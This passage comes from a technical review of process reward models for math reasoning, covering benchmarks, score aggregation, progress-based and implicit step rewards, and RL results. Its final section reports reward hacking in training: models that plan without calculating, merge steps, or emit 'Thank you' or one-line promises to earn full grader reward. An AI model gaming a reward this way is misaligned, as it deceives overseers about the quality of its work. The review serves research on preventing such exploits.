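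In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also show the grader the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The grader checks whether each step agrees with what came before, is valid in itself, works toward solving the problem, and proves useful afterwards. Seeing later steps cut the share of cases in which the grader marked the wrong step as the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Many of these mistakes came from detours that the solution later corrected. However, the grader needs a finished solution, so in beam search the generator has to complete every candidate before the grader can score its latest step.

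Written critiques take far more computation than scoring heads. If a solution has ten steps and each critique takes 200 tokens, one critique per step comes to 2,000 generated tokens, and eight per step to 16,000. At eight per step, grading 64 candidate solutions would take about a million tokens, while a scoring head would read each solution once. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that generative graders usually judge better but are harder to train, and recommend scoring heads where computing power is limited.

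### Combining the step scores

Different rules for combining step scores can pick different winners. Consider three solutions:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | **0.324** | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| six steps at 0.8 | 0.262 | **0.8** | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.8 |
| nine steps at 0.95, with one at 0.05 in the middle | 0.032 | 0.05 | **0.86** | 0.71 | **0.95** |

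The product is highest for the shortest solution, although its last step looks doubtful. The mean is highest for the third solution, in which the grader scores one step as almost certainly wrong. The *geometric mean*, the $T$-th root of the product, removes the penalty for length. Multiplying scores only makes sense if they lie between 0 and 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore multiplies the scores of graders that output probabilities and takes the minimum for PQM, whose scores can be any number.

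The best rule for combining step scores also depends on the labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the product and the minimum worked better for graders trained on human or model-judged labels, while the last score worked better for graders trained on rollout labels. A rollout label estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last estimate already accounts for the whole solution. Multiplying estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 would give a score of 0.25 to a solution that has reached the right answer.

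In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much the rule for combining step scores matters when the scores stay fixed. With one of Qwen's PRMs and 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions on 216 of 500 problems, but the product got 372 answers right and the geometric mean 369. Zheng also deleted a step from one solution per problem and rescored it. Across seven graders and two datasets, this changed the selected solution 9.6 percentage points more often under the product, which tends to rise when a factor below 1 is removed. The choice of rule therefore matters more for selecting sound reasoning than for selecting right answers.

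### ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests a grader on the steps themselves, which is more direct than testing whether it chooses solutions with right answers. Each of its 3,400 cases contains a problem and a solution, and the grader must output the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. False calculations, invalid deductions and missing justifications all count as errors. Each of the four problem sets has its own F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a grader that accepts everything scores 0. On the MATH problems, Math-Shepherd accepted 82.0% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 18.0% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 29.5, compared with an ordinary average of 50.

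Graders did worse on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, scored 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4. People also find some of the errors hard to locate. The first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, and the rest needed a fourth or fifth annotator, so a perfect score on those problems may not be realistic.

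### The Qwen study: two tests, opposite rankings

The Qwen team set out to build a PRM by the usual method. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from every step. They then trained one PRM on hard labels, another on soft labels, and a third on PRM800K. To test the PRMs, they had each one choose among eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem in seven benchmarks, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores.

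None of the three graders beat majority voting, which averaged 66.2%. The hard-label grader reached 65.5%, the PRM800K grader 64.9% and the soft-label grader 64.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. Majority voting is harder to beat when the generator is strong. In the CRM experiments, majority voting among eight solutions reached 46.2% on MATH-500, while an ordinary PRM reached 54.2%.

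The team next compared sources of labels. For the model-judged labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each step of the same 860,000 solutions that the team had labelled with rollouts.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
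| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on ProcessBench and best-of-8. The model trained on human labels used the fewest samples and was the best of the three at finding errors, but the worst at selecting solutions. The three models' best-of-8 scores differ by only a point, while their ProcessBench scores differ by 16. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, so a low score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other.

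On OlympiadBench, the grader trained on Qwen's rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the grader trained on human labels. This is probably because all eight rollouts often fail on hard problems even when they start from a correct step, so the grader learns to mark correct steps as wrong. On GSM8K, where rollouts rarely fail this way, the rollout-trained grader had the higher F1 score, 74.0 to 68.2.

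The rankings reversed because best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose that of eight solutions to the class problem, one is B and seven are copies of C. A grader that detects the error in B's first line has no sound solution to choose and may return C's wrong answer, 12, while a grader that misses the error returns B and gets the point. False positives like B are more common on harder problems, so graders that detect errors lose more points there.

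Many graders do miss these errors. ProcessBench contains 521 faulty solutions with right answers. Averaged over its four problem sets, the PRM800K grader located the error in 38.2% of them, and a grader that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's data located it in 3.8%. Rollout labels and best-of-N also both depend only on whether an answer is right.

When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely decides its rank. Four open PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions: Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, an *implicit* PRM that derives its step scores from outcome labels. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were working much like ORMs. The Qwen team attributes this to tuning PRMs for best-of-N. Developers who keep whichever version selects the most correct answers will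 tend to keep versions that judge the answer and ignore the reasoning.

**Consensus filtering.** To address this, the team combined two imperfect sources of labels, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. Both would place D's first error at step 2, so the filter keeps D. With hard labels, one lucky rollout makes B's first step look right, but the judge should label it wrong, so the filter discards B.

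The filter kept only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A grader trained on those did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore reduces training time but not labelling, because every solution needs both kinds of label before it can be filtered.

Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. The team suggests that noise had hidden the difference, and that giving a perfectly correct step a soft label below 1 makes correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish. When they required more than one successful rollout to label a step correct, results got worse as the threshold rose.

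The team's released PRMs use consensus filtering and hard labels. The 7B version scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72B version scored 69.3% and 78.3. The team's 72B ORM scored 68.9% on best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. At 72B, step labels hardly improved the choice of answers but doubled the score for finding errors.

### PRMBench and later results

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on particular kinds of error, using 6,216 cases. GPT-4o rewrote correct PRM800K solutions to introduce a chosen flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. The benchmark scores the grader on every step, not only the first wrong one. Its metric, PRMScore, combines an F1 score for finding bad steps with another for accepting good ones. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8.

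Many PRMs approved nearly every step. One accepted 95.0% of the good steps but caught only 13.0% of the bad ones. Scores were low partly because PRMBench counts a redundant step as a flaw, whereas developers usually train PRMs to accept the steps that PRM800K labels neutral. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 50.4 on redundancy, no better than chance, but 73.9 on the soundness categories.

Song's team also found almost no relation between PRMScore and best-of-8 accuracy across seven PRMs, with a rank correlation of −0.05. The result is consistent with Qwen's but supports it only weakly, because the seven best-of-8 averages ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%, which left little variation for any score to predict.

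| Grader | Type | ProcessBench F1 | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | verdict without critique | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | scoring head | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | scoring head | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| R-PRM-7B | critique | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | critique and code | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-4B | critique, sees later steps | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GPRM-14B | critique, sees later steps | 75.8 | 74.6 |
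| GPT-4o | general model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | general reasoning model | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| o1-mini | general reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 (394 cases) |

The newest results are GPRM's, from November 2026. GPRM has a large lead on PRMBench, but part of its training data comes from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, so familiarity with that data may have helped. On ProcessBench, GPRM-14B still scores below Qwen's much larger PRM from early 2025, while GenPRM-7B scores above that PRM when it votes over several critiques.

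On ProcessBench, every specialised grader in the table scores well below o1-mini, a small model from 2024. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions. Today's frontier models write near-perfect olympiad proofs, so they very likely locate errors better than any model in the table. Small PRMs are still useful for scoring millions of steps, where a frontier model's critiques would cost too much.

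Both benchmarks consist mainly of mathematics. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. PRMs and general models were both much worse at locating errors there. The PRMs tended to miss errors, while the general models tended to report errors in correct steps. Nearly all of these PRMs had been trained only on mathematics. Logical errors made up 65% of the mistakes in the new test and miscalculations only 9%, so skill at checking arithmetic would have helped little.

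## Step-level rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers can also use step scores as rewards while a model trains. When the only reward comes from checking the final answer, GRPO lowers the probability of solution D's correct first line, $3b = 24$, as well as its false second line, $b = 6$. Over many samples, the first line's probability recovers because most solutions that start with it reach the correct answer, but longer solutions need more samples. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

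### How a step reward enters the return

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, write the advantage of token $t$ as

$$A_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s - b$$

where $r_s$ is the reward at token $s$, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $b$ is the baseline. The sum is the *return*. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward on the last token, the return is the same everywhere in the solution.

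If a PRM instead places a reward at the end of each step, a token's return depends only on the rewards for its own step and later ones. Suppose D's three steps earn +1, −1 and −1. Adding up the rewards gives returns of −1, −2 and −1, so the false second step is penalized most. The correct first step is also penalized, because its return includes the later negative rewards. Most methods add up the rewards in this way, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one that uses the lowest reward instead.

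Early gains from such rewards were modest, typically one or two points. Math-Shepherd's step-by-step PPO beat PPO with an ORM by about two points on GSM8K.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the usual step scores measure the wrong thing. They reward a step for its *progress*, the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer:

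$$\Delta_t^{\mu} = V^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t}) - V^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t-1})$$

Here $V^\mu$ is the success rate when a model $\mu$ completes the solution. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model trained to predict this change.

Their argument begins with an example from beam search. Suppose a beam holds two unfinished solutions, and the generator proposes three next steps for each. One step lowers the stronger solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises the weaker solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. A PRM that scores the chance of success after each step ranks the first step higher, even though it made success less likely. Because the beam has room for only two candidates, the weaker solution can drop out despite its improvement.

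Setlur's team therefore scores a step by

$$V^{\pi}(x, s_{1:t}) + \alpha\, \Delta_t^{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the model they want to improve, $\mu$ is a second model called the *prover*, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If the prover's success rates change by the same amounts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the two steps score 0.525 and 0.60, and the search keeps the second. In reinforcement learning, the same expression weights each step in the policy gradient.

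### Why the model's own progress adds nothing

The obvious choice of prover is the model itself. Suppose it solves the class problem 40% of the time from the start, and that its chance of success changes as follows while it writes solution D:

| Step of D | Chance before | Chance after | Progress | Progress from here to the end | Outcome (0) minus chance before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3b = 24$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
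| $b = 6$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 12 girls | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last two columns are identical because the intermediate chances cancel in the sum, leaving the outcome minus the chance before the step. That chance doesn't depend on which step the model takes next, so subtracting it as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Crediting each step only with its own progress gives the same credit on average. The first step of a failed solution now gets +0.4 instead of −0.4, but +0.4 is also the average return of all solutions that begin with this step, since 80% succeed and have a return of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, while the other 20% have −0.4. Adding $\alpha$ times the model's own progress to the outcome reward therefore multiplies the expected gradient by $1 + \alpha$ without changing its direction, though it can still reduce noise. Setlur and colleagues classify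 VinePPO, which estimates the policy's own step advantages from fresh rollouts, as this special case and expect smaller gains from it.

The cancellation also occurs with any other prover, as long as the return sums progress to the end of the solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, as a result, the best policy under these rewards is also the best under the original reward, whichever fixed policy supplies the advantages. The two total rewards differ only by a constant, the prover's own success rate. Setlur's team avoids the cancellation by crediting each step only with its own progress, measured by a different prover. This changes the gradient, but the guarantee no longer applies, and a badly chosen prover can move the model away from correct answers.

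Rewarding each step by the prover's success rate is riskier than rewarding it by the change in that rate. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* constructs a problem in which the policy that maximises success-rate rewards falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a third of the maximum. In Setlur's experiments, models trained with these rewards learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover usually succeeds after that line, so the line earns a high reward even though it makes no progress. Rewarding the change in success rate would give it about zero.

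### Neither too strong nor too weak

Progress is close to zero at every step if the prover is very strong, because it can recover from almost any step, or very weak, because it fails whatever the step. Such provers can't be used to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

A convenient family of provers is best-of-$K$, which samples $K$ completions from the base model and keeps a correct one if there is any. Its success rate is

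$$V^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - V^{\pi})^K$$

Suppose the base model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, a gap of 0.20. With $K = 4$, the rates are 34% and 76%, and the gap grows to 0.42. With $K = 32$, the rates are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, assuming exact values for every step. The bound is proportional to

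$$\text{Var}_{\pi}\big[\Delta^{\mu}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Delta^{\mu}\Delta^{\pi}\big]$$

averaged over partial solutions. The first term is large when the prover separates the steps the model tends to write. The second is negative when the prover and the model disagree about which steps help. Neither term requires the prover to be the better solver, so a weak model can help to train a stronger one.

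They first tested this on a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in its output. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, fine-tuned on MATH. In beam search, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 9B model was a better prover for the 27B model than the 27B model itself. Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM and, according to the abstract, 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient.

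The reinforcement learning experiments started from 2B and 9B models already trained with RFT. PAV rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. The paper reports that PAV rewards were five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards. It gives the accuracy gain over outcome rewards as more than 6% in the abstract and more than 7% in the results section. The 2B RFT model was the best prover for both, although the models being trained overtook it within a few updates.

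The efficiency figure excludes the compute used to train the verifier. For each base model, the team labelled more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 rollouts each, or about six million rollouts. Training the 2B model took 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or some 320,000 solutions. Training a single model may therefore require more sampling with PAVs than without them. The saving is more plausible when several training runs share one verifier.

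### Entropy-regularized rewards

PAVs measure success by a plain average over rollouts. Reinforcement learning often has a second goal, staying close to a reference model, and that changes the value of a partial solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive the value that fits this combined goal:

$$V_\eta(x, s_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s_{1:t})}\Big[e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}\Big]$$

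The reference model generates the rollouts, and $1/\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The exponential gives successes extra weight. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the label is 0.29 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.79 at $\eta = 10$. It approaches the soft label, 0.125, as $\eta$ approaches zero, and the hard label, 1, as $\eta$ approaches infinity.

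Intermediate values of $\eta$ worked best. For choosing among samples, the best value was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on GSM8K. This is probably because a single success on a difficult problem is weaker evidence that a step is sound, so labels close to hard labels contain more errors on MATH.

The team also trained two policies with these graders. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

| Labels used to train the grader | Mistral-7B (%) | DeepSeekMath-7B (%) |
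|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9 / 28.6 | 82.0 / 42.8 |
| Soft | 78.5 / 30.4 | 82.9 / 42.8 |
| Hard | 79.0 / 31.5 | 82.4 / 43.8 |
| Entropy-regularized | 79.7 / 32.5 | 83.4 / 44.7 |

The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but it is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The policy generates 16 solutions per problem and is trained on those the grader scores highest, so individual steps don't have their own returns. The comparison also lacks a run that selects solutions by their final answers. In Math-Shepherd's experiments, ordinary RFT started from the same scores and gained just over a point on each test, so the grader may have helped mainly on MATH, although the training problems were different.

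### PRIME: step rewards from outcome labels

Both methods so far need many rollouts from each labelled step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids them with an *implicit PRM*. It begins as an ORM whose score for a whole solution is a scaled log-ratio between the model in training, $\pi_\phi$, and a reference model:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

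One version trains $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ with the usual cross-entropy on final-answer labels. The probability of a solution is a product over its tokens, so the score is a sum over them:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_t r_\phi(y_t), \qquad r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token, and the sum of the terms within a step is the step's reward. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, and the "6" in $b = 6$ has a probability of 0.3 under the reference model and 0.1 under the trained model. The token's reward is then $0.05 \ln(1/3) \approx -0.055$.

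Such a split might seem arbitrary, since the labels cover only whole solutions. But the quantity $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is just the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations leaves the ratio for the part already written, so

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_\phi(y_i) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

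This is the entropy-regularized value with $\eta = 1/\beta$ and the learned score in place of the checked answer. A token's reward is the change in that value, so the reward is a form of progress with the reference model as prover. The reward tracks real progress more closely when the learned score predicts correctness better.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. It measured improvement by best-of-N, so step labels might still have helped with locating errors.

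Cui and colleagues built PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) on this idea. In each round:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. An answer checker grades them, and a filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM trains on the same solutions and grades.
4. The policy trains on an advantage that adds the return from the token rewards to the checked outcome. Each part has a baseline taken from the other solutions to the same problem.

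The implicit PRM starts as a copy of the policy, so it needs no separate training stage. Starting from the policy worked better than starting from a PRM already trained on 500,000 extra examples, probably because that PRM had learned from other models' solutions. A PRM that was not updated during training became steadily worse at telling the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outcome-only training needed 2.5 times as many steps as PRIME to reach the same training reward, and PRIME's final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each PRIME step took 28% longer by the paper's timings, so PRIME was about twice as fast overall. The starting model averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 steps, outcome-only training had raised this to 36.9% and PRIME to 41.0%. PRIME was five points ahead on MATH-500 but level on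 AIME 2024. In an 800-step run, its lead was 3.7%.

It is less clear that finer credit assignment produced these gains. With $\gamma = 1$, as the paper assumes, the token rewards from $t$ to the end add up to $r_\phi(y)$ minus the partial sum before $t$, the same cancellation as in the table for solution D. In one of the paper's comparisons, using the partial sum only as a baseline for the checked outcome worked much worse than using the token rewards in the return. Those two variants differ only by the term $r_\phi(y)$, a learned score for the whole solution. PRIME may therefore work partly because it adds an up-to-date ORM to the answer check. That would fit Uesato and colleagues' finding that training on an ORM's scores beat training on the answers themselves.

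PRIME needs no step labels, but the model's answers must be checked to provide the outcome reward and to update the implicit PRM during training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to tasks with binary outcomes, although Cui's team also rewarded programs by the share of tests they passed. The later paper's method trains its implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts and computes one log-ratio per action.

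### A comparison on a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a larger gap between the two kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, changing only the reward. The process reward is the share of steps whose calculations match those in GSM8K's human-written solution, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. Three runs mixed the two rewards.

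| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (share of 45 problems) | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, answers without steps) | 33.1 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.49 |
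| Process only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.49 |

The ten-point lead of process rewards is not evidence for step-level credit assignment, because the method averages the matches into one number per solution and GRPO still gives every token the same advantage. That number contains information that an outcome reward lacks, since it draws on intermediate results from the reference solution that an answer checker doesn't use. Partial credit also gives wrong solutions different rewards, so GRPO can learn from a group of five failures, which would provide no training signal with outcome rewards.

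Matching against one reference also means that a correct solution by another route can lose most of its reward, and that a developer needs a written solution to every training problem. According to the abstract, process rewards made the reasoning more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's figures show the opposite for the process-only model. Its reasoning was valid on 10 of the 45 problems, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model. All the results come from single runs, as Palandye and colleagues acknowledge, so the poor result of the 10% mixture may be due to chance.

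### Whether outcome data can suffice in principle

For data collected in advance, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that having outcome labels instead of step labels need not matter much. A learner can look for a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. With $n$ solutions of $H$ steps, the error in estimating a new policy's expected reward is at most proportional to

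$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular state and how often the policy behind the data does. Comparing whole solutions would normally give a much larger ratio. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten steps, the whole sequence is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely.

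That advantage largely disappears for language models. The state is everything written so far, so the last step and the state before it together identify the whole solution, and the two ratios become equal. The paper acknowledges this in its analysis of DPO. Learning from step labels is limited by the same poor coverage, so outcome labels remain comparable, but neither kind of label has a strong guarantee.

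The proof also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. Solution B's outcome is 1, and dividing that 1 among the steps can't reveal that the first step is false. The theorem therefore concerns how finely feedback is divided, not errors in the feedback. Within that scope, the paper suggests that gaps between outcome and process supervision come from the algorithms. PRIME's results are consistent with this, since it beat outcome-only training using only outcome labels.

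Models that collect their own data face a harder problem, because they must also explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that learns from outcomes alone. The number of samples it needs is proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and to another measure of coverage, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The algorithm has to fit the step rewards and the values together, because a learner that fits the rewards first can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct its reward estimates.

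They also construct a two-step problem whose reward function has $d$ parameters. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while one that sees only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. The problem is artificial, and the proof doesn't establish whether mathematical reasoning resembles it.

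## How models exploit step-level rewards, and what prevents it

The proofs about step rewards assume that every reward is correct. A learned grader makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning can amplify them far more than best-of-N selection can. Choosing the best of 64 solutions makes any particular solution at most 64 times as likely. If a model writes some odd text once in a million samples, and the grader wrongly scores it highly, best-of-64 returns that text at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once the odd text earns a high reward, each update makes it more common, until the model may write little else. A grader that ranks ordinary solutions well can therefore still fail as a training target.

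In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with PPO, adding a learned reward to the answer check. Adding an ORM's score made little difference, presumably because the answer check already supplied the same information more accurately. Adding scores from a PRM trained on rollout labels made the model worse. Its solutions grew longer and split into more and more steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored "Understand pattern" at 0.98, "Find known numbers" at 0.97 and an emoji at 0.20. Because the return is the sum of these scores, every extra step raised it, and one such solution reached a return of 146.

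Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. *Clip* replaces each score $r_t$ with $\min(r_t - \eta,\, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.9$, "Understand pattern" receives 0 and the emoji −0.70, so padding no longer increases the total reward. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Most scores then cancel in the sum, so adding steps can't raise it without limit. Both corrections stabilised training on 1.5B and 7B models. Clip's weakness is that no step can receive more than zero, so the process reward never favours writing a step over leaving it out.

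### Summing the rewards or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the problem to the addition. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often score each solution by its worst step, but reinforcement learning normally sums the rewards. Their method, PURE, replaces this *sum-form* return with a *min-form* one. If step $w$ has the lowest reward in a solution of $n$ steps, the return at step $t$ is

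$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose a failed solution has two good planning steps followed by two bad calculations:

| Step | Reward | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If we ignore baselines, the sum-form makes the first step more likely and the calculations less likely, even though the solution failed. Repeated over many problems, this teaches the model to plan and to avoid calculating. The min-form avoids this by lowering the probability of every step up to the worst one, but it is less precise because it penalizes the two good steps as much as the bad one, much as an answer check would.

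To implement the min-form, PURE rescales the rewards and then adds them up as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. At $T = 0.1$, the value the team used, the returns in the example are −0.79, −0.79, −0.79 and −0.02.

The team trained their PRM on PRM800K, and it was a good selector. Choosing among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it reached 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. As a sum-form reward, the same PRM ruined Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the min-form, average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

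| Base model | Untrained (%) | Answer check only (%) | PRM only (%) | PRM, with answers for 10% of problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone performed about as well as the answer check, and runs with a PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed without one. That figure doesn't count the resources needed for the PRM and its human labels. The mixed reward's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the answer check 60.0%. Without AMC23, the mixed reward's lead on this model shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. Its lead on the other two models is still over three points without AMC23, so the mixture probably helps.

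### Three exploits and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models raised the process reward without solving problems better.

A model can exploit step-level rewards by planning a solution without carrying it out. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use, but never put in a number. The sum-form causes this (see the table above) because the PRM scored planning steps higher than attempts at calculation.

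The software splits solutions into steps at blank lines, and one model stopped writing blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step. This happened because the baseline subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step at every step. If each solution's process rewards add up to 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, the first step of a six-step solution has an advantage of $0.6 - 6 \times 0.1 = 0$, while a one-step solution has an advantage of $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The team fixed this with a baseline computed per token, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

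*ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a different cause. Its model at first marked its steps with headings, but after training on process rewards and a length penalty, a large share of its solutions had one heading or none. A related model trained without the penalty kept a much wider range of step counts, so the penalty seems to have been the main cause.

In every run that used only the PRM, the model eventually stopped writing solutions and produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM scores each line using only the text up to that point, so an opening line's score can't reflect the missing solution, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. The min-form delayed this failure but didn't prevent it, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at training step 270. The scores in the table come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't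 include this decline.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with another PRM in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using the lowest step score from Qwen's 7B PRM as the only reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Using the lowest score favours this exploit, since a solution with a single harmless step has no weak step to lower its score. The PRM's scores also depended little on the question, and deleting it lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.07 on average.

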